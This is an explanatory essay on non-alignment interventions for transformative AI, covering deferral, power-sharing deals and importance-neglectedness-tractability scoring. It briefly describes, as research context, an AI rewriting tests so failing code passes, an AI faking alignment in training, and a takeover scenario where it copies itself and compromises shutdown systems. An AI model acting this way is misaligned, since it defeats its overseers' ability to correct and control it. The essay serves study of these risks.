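# Non-alignment interventions for transformative AI, and how to compare them

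## What are non-alignment interventions?

A non-alignment intervention is an attempt to improve the outcome of transformative AI by means other than aligning it with human intentions. Transformative AI is AI that changes society about as much as the industrial revolution did, or more. Most research on the dangers of such AI is about making it do what people want, or at least keeping it under human control. People who propose non-alignment interventions generally support that research, but they think much also depends on who controls the AI, how well those people reason, how they treat other beings, and what an AI would do if it escaped control. Their proposals range from safeguards against AI-assisted coups to treaties on mining asteroids.

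### Basic terms

AI systems that took over most scientific research and brought a century's worth of new technology within ten years would be transformative, even if people still did all the nursing and bricklaying. Some economists use the term more narrowly. *The Economics of p(doom)* (Growiec and Prettner, 2025) defines transformative AI as AI that can eventually outperform humans in all economically valuable tasks and fully automate labour, so the systems above would not count until they could also nurse and lay bricks. The wider sense is more useful here because many of the problems at issue could arrive before full automation.

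Alignment means making an AI system try to do what its developers or users intend. If a programmer asks an AI to repair a program that fails its tests, an aligned AI repairs the program. A misaligned AI pursues goals its developers did not intend, and might instead rewrite the tests so that any program passes. Under this definition, the intention does not have to be good, so an AI that faithfully compiles a list of dissidents for a secret police force is aligned with its user.

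In an AI takeover, misaligned AI gains lasting control over the future against human wishes. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) describes how this might happen. In its scenario, an AI with its own goals pretends to be aligned during training because developers would otherwise correct it. By the time anyone notices, it has copied itself widely and compromised the systems that could shut it down.

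An intelligence explosion is a period in which AI speeds up AI research, making progress far faster. For example, AI systems doing research might double the performance of the next generation, which then achieves the next doubling sooner. This loop sustains itself only if each doubling of research effort at least doubles performance. If the second generation achieves a 1.5-fold gain and the third a smaller one, progress speeds up briefly and then levels off. MacAskill and Moorhouse put the chance of a self-sustaining loop in software at about 50%.

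MacAskill and Moorhouse expect a great acceleration even without the loop. In early 2025, the cost of running AI at a given level of performance was falling about tenfold a year, and the computing power available to run it was growing about 2.5-fold. Together, these trends allow the "AI population" to grow 25-fold a year, while the number of human researchers grows by about 4%. In their model, a century of technological progress in a decade requires total research effort to rise at least 600-fold over that decade. They raise the requirement to 10,000-fold to allow for slow experiments and scarce equipment. Their conservative scenario, which starts once AI matches human researchers, still yields a ten-million-fold rise. But the calculation assumes that AI effort can largely substitute for human effort across research, which a sceptic would challenge first.

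### The "all or nothing" view

In their paper, MacAskill and Moorhouse argue against the view that the future depends on alignment alone, a view they consider common among people who expect superintelligence (AI far smarter than humans). According to this view, humanity will permanently lose its power if alignment fails, whatever other preparations it has made. If alignment succeeds, people can use the aligned AI to solve their remaining problems.

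A little notation shows what the view commits its holders to. Let *p* be the chance that people keep control of AI, *A* the average value of the futures in which they do, and *B* the average value of the futures in which they do not. The expected value of the future is then

*pA* + (1 − *p*)*B*.

On the all-or-nothing view, *A* is close to the best possible and *B* is close to zero, whatever anyone does beforehand, so only *p* is worth trying to change. Non-alignment interventions are mostly attempts to raise *A* or *B*. Suppose, for illustration, that *p* is 0.7, *A* is 0.5 on a scale where 1 is the best possible value, and *B* is 0. Raising *A* to 0.6 then adds 0.07 to the total, as much as raising *p* to 0.84. A defender of the view has to argue either that *A* is unlikely to fall well short of the best possible or that people can't do much about it before aligned AI arrives to help (the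 case for deferral).

There are two reasons for doubting the view, one for each letter. The first is that people who control aligned AI may use it badly. A dictator today depends on soldiers and officials who can desert, and MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that an army of aligned machines would remove that check. Chi Nguyen (2024), in *AI things that are perhaps as important as human-controlled AI*, doubts that current processes put humanity's wisest and most moral people at the top, and cites factory farming as a sign of how much needless harm people will tolerate. Beth Barnes (2021), in *Considerations on interaction between AI and expected value of the future*, adds a statistical point. The preferences of many people, taken together, steer society at present, and that aggregate is more moderate and more reliably kind than a randomly chosen individual. AI that concentrates power could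 do away with the averaging. (MacAskill and Moorhouse cite Barnes's post in a footnote on the all-or-nothing view, which is a little odd, since much of it concerns the ways a future without extinction could still go wrong.)

Barnes also sets out the hopeful case, which is that most people would like the world to be good for most sentient beings if this required little sacrifice from them, and technology keeps reducing the sacrifice needed. One commenter on the post went further and argued that bad values mostly come from mistakes in reasoning, which later reflection will correct. Another replied that these are not innocent mistakes, because people hold some beliefs for status within their group and might ask their AI to make those beliefs permanent. Whether a society with aligned AI would drift towards good values without help depends largely on which commenter is right. MacAskill is pessimistic.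 In *Better Futures* (2025) he puts the chance of surviving this century, in the sense of avoiding a near-total loss of value, above 80%, but expects a surviving civilisation to achieve less than a tenth of the value of the best feasible future.

The second reason for doubt is that futures in which people lose control may differ in value. Lukas Finnveden observes in *Project Ideas: Backup Plans & Cooperative AI* (2024) that an AI that wanted the resources of the whole universe could leave people the solar system while giving up almost nothing, whereas a spiteful AI would actively try to frustrate what others want. *B* can therefore be above or below zero. In a rough research note, *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover* (2025), Tom Davidson of Forethought, which published MacAskill and Moorhouse's paper, leans towards thinking that a takeover by AI would be less bad than one by a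 person or small group. He reasons that developers train AI systems to be kind and honest, whereas the sort of person who seizes absolute power is likely to be self-obsessed and may be sadistic. He also gives serious reasons to think the opposite: the values of future AI are far more uncertain than those of humans, a takeover would itself be evidence that training had gone wrong, and developers may increasingly train AI on automated tasks that reward little besides success.

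This second reason is much less well supported than the first. History offers plenty of evidence about what people do with power but none about what a superintelligent AI would do with it, and the polite behavior of current chatbots is weak evidence. Some people also doubt that there is much middle ground between success and ruin. One commenter on Barnes's post feared that AI that narrowly missed alignment would keep people alive in misery. Another replied that misaligned AI would probably leave no people at all, so if people survive, the AI is probably aligned. Nguyen wants more work on uncontrolled AI but still guesses that it matters less than work on futures under human control, and calls that guess "historically very unstable".

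### How the idea developed

The oldest work of this kind concerns s-risks, or risks of suffering on an astronomical scale. According to Nguyen, by 2024 the Center on Long-Term Risk had spent many years working on ways other than alignment to reduce the suffering AI might cause. Its researchers study how to keep spite out of AI systems. They also work on safe Pareto improvements, which are changes in how parties bargain that leave none of them worse off than they would have been under their default way of bargaining, whatever its outcome.

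Finnveden, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, gathered a broader set of neglected topics in a 2023 memo and compared them with alignment on importance, neglectedness and tractability. In his series of lists, *Project Ideas for Making Transformative AI Go Well, Other Than by Working on Alignment* (2024), he turned the topics into tasks, tagged each with the skills it needs, and grouped them under four headings: governance during explosive growth, epistemics (how people come to hold accurate beliefs), the sentience and rights of digital minds, and backup plans together with cooperative AI. Two months later, Nguyen's list added a judgement, for many of its items, on whether the work matters more with or without human control. MacAskill and Moorhouse made the general argument in 2025. They derived a long list of challenges from the speed of technological change and asked which of them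 people could safely leave to aligned AI. Forethought's *Concrete projects to prepare for superintelligence* (2026) described organisations that someone could found, such as an independent evaluator of AI character, a broker for deals with AI systems and a think tank on space.

The proposals in these works fall into a handful of families.

| Family | Example | When it matters |
|---|---|---|
| Spreading power | Give many parties access to the most advanced AI | Mainly if people keep control |
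| Improving judgement | Score public figures on their past predictions | Mainly if people keep control |
| Cooperation and bargaining | Build safe Pareto improvements into AI negotiators | Both |
| Planning for an emergency or slowdown | Agree in advance what counts as the start of an intelligence explosion | Mainly if people keep control |
| Backup plans for misaligned AI | Train AI in ways that make spite less likely | Mainly if people lose control |
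| Widening moral concern | Let digital minds refuse tasks for good reasons | Both |
| Rules for space | Require wide international consent for missions beyond the solar system | Mainly if people keep control |
| Choosing an AI's character | Have AI refuse to help with power grabs | Both |
| Making AI averse to risk | Train AI to prefer a safe, modest gain to a gamble | Both |

Some of these verdicts are Nguyen's. Making AI wiser seems most important to Nguyen if people stay in control, and might do good or harm if they do not. Safe Pareto improvements are also most valuable under human control, because much of the benefit goes to the people whose AI adopts them. An uncontrolled AI could still use them when dealing with AIs elsewhere in the universe that share some human values. Other verdicts depend on who would have to act. A space treaty binds governments, and an AI that had seized power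 would have little reason to honour it. Widening moral concern is listed under "both" partly because Finnveden suggests that an AI with some sense of justice might treat people better if they had taken AI welfare seriously.

Misalignment and loss of control are separate events. An AI might have the wrong goals but be too weak to take over, while its successors would be strong enough. Forethought suggests paying such an AI to reveal its misalignment and help with alignment research, with an independent organisation holding the money in escrow. This would mainly help people keep control, so it raises *p*, as alignment work does.

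### Where the boundary with alignment blurs

Most families in the table act on laws, institutions or people. The last two, like the backup plans, act on the AI, often with the same training methods that alignment researchers use.

An AI's character includes how obedient, honest, cooperative and altruistic it is, and in what circumstances. In a 2026 80,000 Hours podcast interview, *Will MacAskill on why AI character matters even more than you think*, MacAskill describes two extremes. One is an AI that works like a hammer, which its owner can use to drive in a nail or break a skull. The other is an AI with goals entirely its own, which might help if someone pays it. He is interested in where between these extremes an AI should sit. Companies already answer this question in documents that set out how their models should behave. *The importance of AI character* (MacAskill and Davidson, 2026)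 credits two of these documents, Claude's constitution and OpenAI's model spec, with drawing attention to the subject.

Alignment research is about how to get an AI to follow a chosen target, while work on character is about what that target should be. MacAskill and Moorhouse give the example of an AI that is instructed to obey both the US Constitution and the President, and then receives an order that may be unconstitutional. Technical skill at alignment will not settle how sure the AI must be before it refuses. The choice of character still has some importance if alignment falls short, because some of the intended character may survive. In *AI character is a big deal*, Forethought argues that character affects the problems that remain after alignment (*A* in the notation above), the chance of a takeover (*p*) and the value of a world that AI has taken over (*B*).

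Risk aversion is a narrower trait. In *Risk-Averse AIs*, Elliott Thornley and MacAskill propose training AI to treat resources as having diminishing marginal utility, so that each extra unit is worth less to it than the last. For example, a misaligned AI might have a 25% chance of seizing 100 units of resources by rebelling, and get nothing if it fails, while its developers offer it a guaranteed 10 units to cooperate. If it values resources in proportion to their amount, rebellion is worth 25 to it and the offer 10, so it rebels. If it values them by their square root, rebellion is worth 0.25 × 10 = 2.5 and the offer about 3.2, so it accepts the offer, even though its goals are still wrong. They argue that an aligned AI with the same attitude could remain just as useful.

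This approach requires training to instil the trait, so it needs partial success at shaping AI, though not full alignment. Finnveden argues that partial success is plausible because a lack of spite may be much easier to produce than corrigibility, an AI's willingness to let people correct it or shut it down, which may be an unnatural property. But the trait has to hold up in strange situations where people no longer have full control, and developers cannot easily recreate those in advance. He therefore wants experiments on how far such traits carry over from training to unfamiliar settings.

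Shaping an AI's character can also work against alignment. In *AI should be a good citizen, not just a good assistant*, Forethought proposes giving AI drives to benefit people other than its user. It concedes that this might raise the risk of a takeover, since an AI that cares how the world turns out has a motive to take control of it. To reduce that risk, Forethought favors virtues and rules of thumb that apply in particular contexts over goals that the AI would pursue everywhere.

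## Why not leave these problems to aligned AI?

The all-or-nothing view is persuasive largely because aligned AI is expected to help with other problems. After an AI takeover, people would not get to decide how to divide up the asteroids or what rights to give digital minds. With aligned AI, they could hand such questions to vast numbers of advisers far smarter than they are. On this view, work on those questions today is wasted either way. This is the case for deferral, which means leaving a problem for later, more capable AI to help solve.

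A rough calculation strengthens the case for leaving these problems to aligned AI. Suppose twenty people spend five years, or 100 researcher-years, working out how courts should treat contracts between AI systems. If 30,000 AI researchers were each as productive as a person, they would put in the same effort in little more than a day, and by then the actual properties of those AI systems would be known. The twenty people could have spent their five years on alignment instead.

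MacAskill and Moorhouse grant in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* that waiting is often right. For example, if AI is about to dramatically speed up the search for new drugs, a chemist who looks for candidates by hand today makes a difference only until that AI arrives and far outproduces her. But they also list drug development among the fields where slow and expensive experiments will hold AI back, so building capacity for clinical trials today might still be useful afterwards. People can often sensibly defer one task within a problem, but not the whole problem.

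Backup plans for misaligned AI also can't be left to aligned AI, because they are meant for futures in which there is no aligned AI to do the work. For the other interventions, the dispute is mostly about timing.

### Problems and deadlines that come first

AI will improve at different tasks at different rates, so it may speed up the work that causes a problem before the work that would solve it. MacAskill and Moorhouse think AI might become able to distort public debate before anyone can use AI to govern such systems competently. They also expect people to try to seize power with AI before AI tries to seize power itself. A group that had used mid-level AI to take over a country would control the superintelligence that might otherwise have undone the coup.

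The chance to act on a problem can also pass before the problem arrives. Governments are now setting the norms for autonomous weapons, and those norms may affect how large their drone armies become. The same goes for space, where the last significant treaty has stood almost unchanged for nearly sixty years. Political terms and most chief executives' tenures last for years, and replacing someone can take months or longer, so whoever holds these posts when superintelligence arrives will probably still hold them while the most important decisions are made. They may also have no time to learn more about AI than they already know.

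Even excellent AI advisers would do little to shorten delays of this kind. The world's governments might still be unable to agree on a form of global governance within a month. MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine the last century compressed into ten years, with people thinking and acting no faster than they did. The Cuban missile crisis then lasts 31 hours, and President Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide how to answer Khrushchev's ultimatum. Robert Kennedy, who took part in the real negotiations, believed that being forced to decide within 24 hours would have led to a quite different and much riskier decision.

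Starting early also has less tangible advantages. The first people to write carefully about a problem tend to shape how others discuss it, and an organisation that has given even-handed answers for years will have a reputation that a newcomer lacks. If politicians and company heads believe that an outcome acceptable to everyone is within reach, they also have less reason to grab power for fear of what their rivals would do with it. These advantages are plausible but hard to measure, and early work can also entrench a bad framing.

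### Sharing power before anyone has won

One of these deadlines is the moment when it becomes clear who will control superintelligence. Until then, rivals have a reason to agree to share power. MacAskill and Moorhouse say that a party would prefer a guaranteed 20% of power and resources to a 20% chance of all of it. They suggest that the United States and China could each promise in advance that, if it wins the race, it will respect the other's sovereignty and share the benefits.

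Only some parties prefer a guaranteed 20% of all resources to a 20% chance of getting everything. Both options give the same expected share, so a party that values resources in proportion to their amount is indifferent between them. A party with diminishing returns prefers the guarantee, just as a risk-averse AI prefers a safe offer to a rebellion. For example, if a party values a share by its square root, the guarantee is worth √0.2, or about 0.447, while the gamble is worth 0.2 × √1 = 0.2.

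Under the same assumption, a party with square-root values and a chance *p* of winning gets an expected value of *p* from the gamble, so it will accept any guaranteed share above *p*². If two such parties have chances *p* and 1 − *p*, the share left to bargain over is 1 − *p*² − (1 − *p*)² = 2*p*(1 − *p*), which shrinks as either party's chance of winning approaches 1.

| Weaker side's chance of winning | Least it would accept | Least the stronger side would accept | Left to bargain over |
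|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 25% | 25% | 50% |
| 20% | 4% | 64% | 32% |
| 5% | 0.25% | 90.25% | 9.5% |
| 0% | 0% | 100% | 0% |

So the opportunity for a deal shrinks as one side pulls ahead, rather than disappearing on the day someone builds superintelligence. If both sides value resources in proportion to how much they get, they have no reason to make a deal at any stage, unless the race itself could end in disaster.

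It is unclear how closely real governments resemble the square-root case. A government that mainly wants its citizens to be rich and safe could get nearly all of that from a fifth of a vastly larger economy, but a fifth would not satisfy a leader who wants one ideology to prevail everywhere. Overconfidence could also prevent a deal. If each side thinks it has an 80% chance of winning, each demands at least 64%, and the demands add up to more than 100%. Even if the parties reached a deal, the winner would have a strong incentive to break its promise. MacAskill and Moorhouse admit that making such commitments credible is very challenging, and they suggest that AI could help. But the parties have to sign while the outcome is still in doubt, and the technology to enforce the deal might come only later.

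### Whether the help gets used

Deferral assumes that good AI advice will reach the people who need it and that they will follow it. MacAskill and Moorhouse give several reasons to doubt this. When they wrote, in early 2025, civil servants working on sensitive matters in the US or UK could not easily use the most powerful public models. Governments can start changing their procurement and data privacy rules now, but getting officials to listen is harder. Officials can already consult impartial experts, yet they choose many advisers for loyalty, personal acquaintance or shared ideology, and some will likewise want an AI that flatters them.

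Early work might also make AI's help available sooner. People could gather good data in a neglected field, or write down well-defined questions for AI to answer once it can. During an intelligence explosion, gaining a few months could add a huge amount of labour when it matters most. Greg Colbourn, who campaigns for a halt to the development of superintelligence, objected in the forum discussion of *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* that getting superintelligent help sooner also means facing the danger of takeover sooner. Moorhouse answered that he meant help with particular problems, and did not want to speed up frontier AI in general. In practice, the two may be hard to separate. Getting officials to use existing AI is safer because it avoids this difficulty.

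Unequal access is a separate problem from speed. If only the heads of AI companies, or influential people in one country, have superintelligent advisers, the rest of society may find it hard to hold them to account. The case for deferral doesn't rule this out, because "people" will have solved the remaining problems even if very few of them chose the solutions.

### A test for deferral

For any given task, these replies come down to when the problem arrives, when the chance to act on it ends, and when the right people have useful AI help that they trust. Deferring the task is safe if that help comes before both of the other dates, with enough time left to implement the solution.

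Nanotechnology is one problem that can be left to aligned AI. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect it late in the technological explosion, when AI help with research should be plentiful, and they name no treaty or appointment in the next few years that will determine the outcome. They see limited value in preparing now, but would still like a few people to learn the subject because nanotechnology could affect problems that come sooner.

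Persuasion by AI fails the test. The problem is already arriving. In one experiment that MacAskill and Moorhouse cite, people who talked briefly with GPT-4 about conspiracy theories became about a fifth less confident in them, and the effect was still present about two months later. That AI was arguing for the truth, but advertisers and propagandists have plenty of money to spend on other uses. AI may soon be good enough at checking arguments, but it will help only once people trust it, and that takes a track record. The chance to earn that trust may be closing, because people who expect persuasive AI everywhere may stop listening to any AI. So it makes sense to start building trusted tools early, even if later AI makes the first versions obsolete.

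The dates are not fixed. Sometimes the best early work is to postpone a problem until AI can help, for instance by agreeing to send no probes beyond the solar system for now. The test is also only as reliable as its forecasts, and the most uncertain forecast is when that help will arrive.

### How much AI research does AI already lead?

If AI can do AI research, other kinds of research help may follow quickly. In September 2026, Anthropic estimated in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* that its Claude models led 26% of its AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. A Chinese news report by 杨, *Claude已“主导”Anthropic 26% AI研发工作，3万Agent同时上岗，RSI仍未实现*, explains that "led" means Claude did most of the work while people gave high-level instructions and supervised. Claude at least collaborated on over 90% of the work, but did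 none of it fully autonomously. About 30,000 AI agents were working at the company at once. Days before Anthropic published these figures, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for leading developers to coordinate on slowing down, as Wheatley reported in *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development* (2026).

The 26% comes from ratings by Anthropic's own models, so outside evidence is valuable. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, sent staff into the company for eleven weeks. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times, and it guesses that AI is responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration.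 Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so the estimate is hard for others to check. METR's companion *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with the company that its July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but says it is plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research.

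AI could do much of the labour without speeding up progress by as much, because experiments still need time and computing power. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* guesses that researchers would have to work about five times faster to double the overall pace of AI progress. AI's judgement may also lag behind the amount of work it can do. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* includes a November 2026 test of six models on real tasks from its staff's work. None met the standard Epoch expects of employees, though two were the highest scorers on its capabilities index. On the other hand, The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* describes an internal test of whether Claude could choose a better next step than a human researcher at difficult points in a project. Claude's score rose from 51% in November 2025 to 64% the following April.

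Fixed delays now matter more because AI progresses further during them. If METR's central estimate holds, a four-year term of office spans eight years of AI progress at the earlier pace. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggested treating the automation of half of machine-learning researchers' labour as the official start of an intelligence explosion. The share of work that Claude leads is a different measure, and two data points are weak evidence of a trend, but a straight line through them reaches 50% in about February 2027. Machine-learning researchers can influence companies by refusing to work for them, but the opportunity to do so may already be shrinking, since MacAskill and Moorhouse expect most of that influence to vanish once AI does the research.

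Faster progress also brings AI help sooner, so the same figures can be used to defend deferral. But AI seems to be advancing fastest on well-specified tasks, which speeds up AI development, whereas treaties and the rights of digital minds call for judgement that is hard to score. Even a developer with 30,000 agents may also assign very few of them to problems other than its own. According to 杨, about 6% of the computing power that Anthropic devoted to AI research and development in one week of July went to safety.

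AI companies partly determine how much time remains. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, AI that designs its own successor without human help is not inevitable but could come "sooner than most institutions are prepared for". In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026), Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, responded to a proposal from his counterpart at OpenAI that developers commit not to cross certain capability limits until they can understand and monitor their systems well enough. Kaplan was eager to work on shared measures but saw drawbacks in the one proposed. If developers did hold back, some of the windows above would stay open longer.

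### If takeover is very likely

Some critics accept these points about timing but consider them irrelevant. In the discussion of *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, Colbourn argued that AI takeover "trumps all the others" because it is the default outcome, and that nobody has shown that aligning or controlling superintelligence is possible even in principle. He wants a global moratorium on building superintelligence, which would also eliminate nearly every other problem on the list.

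Moorhouse replied that a risk that could ruin everything else doesn't necessarily deserve all the effort. A car crash beforehand would ruin a wedding, but couples don't spend their whole wedding budget on car safety. Colbourn thought the comparison absurd because crashes are rare. In his version, one of the couple is about to join a Mars mission that half the engineers on the guest list consider deadly, and it is reasonable to spend the whole budget on stopping the launch.

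They also argued over arithmetic. Moorhouse compared someone who puts the chance of takeover at 60% with someone who puts it at 1%. If work on takeover and other work are equally tractable and neglected, the pessimist should think work on takeover 60 times as important as the optimist does, and other work about 0.4 times as important (40 ÷ 99). Colbourn put the chance at about 90%, which changes the figures to 90 times and 0.1 times. These ratios measure how much two people disagree, but someone deciding what to work on needs to compare the two kinds of work. On the same assumptions, and with equal value at stake in each, work on takeover is 1.5 times as important as other work for a person at 60%, and nine times as important for a person at 90%. A big enough difference in neglectedness could outweigh even a factor of nine.

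Most of the disagreement therefore comes from the 90%. In a survey of AI researchers that the paper cites, just over half gave at least a 10% chance of extinction or similarly severe disempowerment through loss of control, so most of them could still be far below Colbourn. He thinks superintelligence would need at least "13 9s" of reliability, meaning a failure rate of about one in ten trillion. Another commenter thought one or two nines might be enough, because an AI would have far fewer real opportunities to take over than Colbourn supposes, and catching it even once would teach developers a great deal. Neither could point to evidence from systems close to superintelligence.

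Colbourn also claims that only a moratorium can prevent takeover, which does not depend on the exact percentage. If he is right, most other preparation is redundant while the moratorium lasts. He accepts that the other problems become relevant once people can build superintelligence safely or decide together to accept the remaining risk. A moratorium would give people more time to prepare for those problems, but they would still have to do the preparation.

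## How are importance, neglectedness and tractability scored?

The chance of a takeover does not by itself tell anyone what to work on. It also matters how many people already work on each problem and how much another person could add. Writers on these topics usually combine such considerations in a formula with three factors. Holden Karnofsky developed the idea around 2013 for GiveWell Labs, which later became Open Philanthropy, and Owen Cotton-Barratt gave it a quantitative form in late 2014. EA Forum's *ITN framework* lists Cotton-Barratt's definitions:

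| Factor | Definition |
|---|---|
| Importance (or scale) | Good done ÷ % of the problem solved |
| Tractability | % of the problem solved ÷ % increase in resources |
| Neglectedness | % increase in resources ÷ extra person or dollar |

Multiplying the three factors cancels the percentages and gives the good done per extra person or dollar. Suppose solving a problem completely would do 1,000 units of good, so solving 1% of it does 10. Suppose also that each 1% increase in staff solves another 0.1% of the problem. If 50 people work on it, one more is a 2% increase and does 10 × 0.1 × 2 = 2 units of good. If 500 people work on it, one more is only a 0.2% increase and does 0.2 units.

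The formula is true by definition. Let *u*(*R*) be the good that *R* resources do, and *U* the good from solving the whole problem. A commenter on Thomas Kwa's *Most problems fall within a 100x tractability range* (2022) worked out that tractability is *R* × *u*′(*R*) ÷ *U*. Importance is *U* and neglectedness is 1/*R*, so the product of all three is *u*′(*R*), the good that the next unit of resources does. Splitting it into three helps only if the parts are easier to estimate than the whole. People usually simplify by assuming logarithmic returns, which means that each doubling of resources solves about the same share of the problem. Tractability then stays constant as a field grows, and we can use a head count to estimate how fast the value of adding another person falls.

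### Finnveden's estimate

In his 2023 memo, Finnveden applied the three factors to the risk that human deliberation goes poorly even if humans keep control of AI, for example because AI becomes extremely persuasive. He thought an estimate that 10% of the value of the future is at stake was easy to defend, and a significantly higher one was reasonable. He counted fewer than ten person-years of work on the problem, including only work that took very fast technological progress into account. He called its tractability "very unclear" and thought further work would be valuable mainly for finding out how tractable the problem is.

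Finnveden did not multiply these figures, but doing so shows how much the result depends on tractability, the missing figure. Kwa's baseline is a problem where each doubling of resources solves 10%. Adding one person-year to ten is about 0.14 of a doubling, so it would solve about 1.4% of the problem and add 0.14% of the value of the entire future. That is hard to believe, so either the problem is far less tractable than Kwa's baseline, or far more than ten person-years have gone into it.

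In *ITN 201*, Lizka Vaintrob (2025) calls the second possibility a common mistake. People often judge the importance of a broad problem but count only a narrow kind of work on it. Her example is improving how institutions make decisions, where people may be tempted to count only those who use that label. Similarly, teachers, journalists and judges affect how well people deliberate, though few of them think about superintelligence. Finnveden did note that his count depended on what sort of work he included.

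### Surviving times Flourishing

MacAskill and Phil Trammell scored two much larger problems in Forethought's *Supplement* (2025). One is the risk of losing nearly everything this century, and the other is the risk of surviving but achieving much less than people could have. They measure value as the difference that intelligent life from Earth makes to the universe. Extinction scores 0 and the best feasible future scores 1. They set aside everything before 2100, on the longtermist view that nearly all the value at stake lies further off. If *V* is the value of the future after that, then

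E[*V*] = P(survive) × E[*V* | survive] + P(not survive) × E[*V* | not survive].

In the first version of the model, survival means reaching 2100 without anything having locked in a future of zero value, so the second term is zero.

A civilisation that survives this century could still collapse in a later one. If nearly all value is very far away, a civilisation that collapses early achieves almost none of it, so only futures that get through both periods matter:

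E[*V*] ≈ *S* × *L* × *F*.

Here *S* is the chance of surviving this century, *L* is the chance of then surviving for a very long time (they suggest a billion years), and *F* is the average value of the futures that do both. MacAskill and Trammell assume that nobody can affect *L* and that it is the same whichever action people choose. Dividing every option by the same number does not change their order, so people can rank actions by

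EV ≈ *S* × *F*,

or Surviving times Flourishing.

This split would be useless if "near-zero" meant exactly zero. Even a takeover by misaligned AI would probably leave a future worth slightly more or less than zero, so preventing it would count as work on *F*. MacAskill and Trammell therefore treat any future within 0.1 percentage points of zero as near-zero, and define *S* as the chance that nothing this century essentially guarantees such a future. They define the best feasible future as the one at the 99.99th percentile of a person's own probability distribution over value, which means the person gives anything better only a 1 in 10,000 chance.

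*S* is therefore not the same as *p*, the chance that people keep control of AI. If AI took over and achieved 5% of the best feasible value, that would count as survival with a low *F*. A future of astronomical suffering would also count as survival, because its value is far below zero rather than near it. In a footnote to MacAskill's 2026 repost of the *Supplement*, he and Trammell admit that this division can be unintuitive. They considered dividing futures by whether humans control them, but found that line very blurry and did not think futures without human control are worth almost nothing. Peter Wildeford had questioned a similar split in a forum debate, *Discussion Thread* (2025), arguing that much catastrophic risk does not come from literal extinction. The looser definition of survival addresses that objection, but makes it harder to say which projects raise *S* and which raise *F*.

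### The scale of each problem

MacAskill and Trammell illustrate the model with *S* = 0.8 and *F* = 0.1, which gives the future an expected value of 0.08. Raising *S* by one percentage point gives 0.81 × 0.1 = 0.081, a gain of 0.001. Raising *F* by one point gives 0.8 × 0.11 = 0.088, a gain of 0.008, or eight times as much. In general, raising *F* by one point adds *S*/*F* times as much value as raising *S* by one point.

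They prefer to compare equal shares of each problem, as Cotton-Barratt's definition of importance does. Removing 1% of the risk raises *S* from 0.8 to 0.802 and adds 0.0002. Removing 1% of the shortfall in Flourishing raises *F* from 0.1 to 0.109 and adds 0.0072, or 36 times as much. For any share *k*, the gains are *kF*(1 − *S*) and *kS*(1 − *F*), so *k* cancels and the ratio is

*S*(1 − *F*) / *F*(1 − *S*).

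The table adds this example to the three pairs of values that MacAskill and Trammell consider a reasonable range.

| *S* | *F* | Gain from 1% less risk | Gain from 1% less shortfall | Ratio | Ratio for one-point gains |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.65 | 0.5 | 0.00175 | 0.00325 | 1.9 | 1.3 |
| 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.0002 | 0.0072 | 36 | 8 |
| 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.000025 | 0.009025 | 361 | 19 |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.000001 | 0.009801 | 9,801 | 99 |

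(The published table gives the last pair of gains as 0.0001 and 0.9801. These are a hundred times too large, and are what people would gain by solving each problem completely. The ratio is correct.)

MacAskill and Trammell lean towards the higher end of this range but, allowing for uncertainty, put the ratio at about 100. That may be too high, because someone unsure which of their three pairs is right should average the gains from each kind of work across the pairs, then take the ratio. With equal weight on each pair, work on Flourishing is only about 12 times as valuable as work on survival, because survival work does so much good in the first pair, where the risk is high and survivors do well. If the other two pairs share the remaining weight equally, the ratio reaches 100 only when the first gets less than 5%.

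The ratio is above 1 whenever *S* is greater than *F*. This answers part of an objection to *Should we aim for flourishing over mere survival?* (2025), the post in which MacAskill introduced the argument. A reader who works on alignment objected that the case required a risk of disaster below 10%, which he considered indefensible. MacAskill replied that if *F* is 0.1 or less, the risk only has to be below 90%, though the argument gets much weaker as the risk rises. If a takeover leaves almost nothing of value and *F* is 0.1, the two problems are equal in scale at Colbourn's risk estimate of 90%, and Flourishing is six times larger at a risk of 60%.

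The blogger Bentham's Bulldog, who now works for Forethought, gives a similar model in *The Case For Trying To Make Good Futures Better* (2026). He supposes a 10% risk of extinction and a 10% chance that survivors reach a near-best future, with every other surviving future worth 1% as much. He says the extinction risk then reduces expected value as much as a 1.9% drop in the odds of a near-best future. On his assumptions the figure should be about 1.2 percentage points, which slightly helps his case. If a near-best future is worth 1, survivors achieve 0.109 on average, so the extinction risk loses 0.0109, and each percentage point off the odds loses 0.9 × 0.99 × 0.01, or about 0.0089.

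Extinction may also destroy less value than it seems. MacAskill and Trammell think it more likely than not that other life on Earth would eventually build a civilisation if only humans died out. They also think there is about an even chance that aliens would otherwise settle this part of the universe. An AI that filled space with worthless structures might therefore crowd out aliens who would have used the space well. Its effect would then be very negative rather than near zero, so, oddly, the AI takeover would count as surviving. MacAskill and Trammell change the baseline to avoid this, because they do not want to win the argument by relabelling preventing takeover as work on Flourishing.

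### How good is the best future?

The denominator of *F* is a guess about how good the future could be. Suppose three people agree that *S* is 0.8 and that surviving futures are worth 10 units on average, but disagree about how much the best feasible future is worth.

| Value of the best feasible future | *F* | Ratio for one-point gains | Ratio for equal shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 units | 0.5 | 1.6 | 4 |
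| 100 units | 0.1 | 8 | 36 |
| 1,000 units | 0.01 | 80 | 396 |

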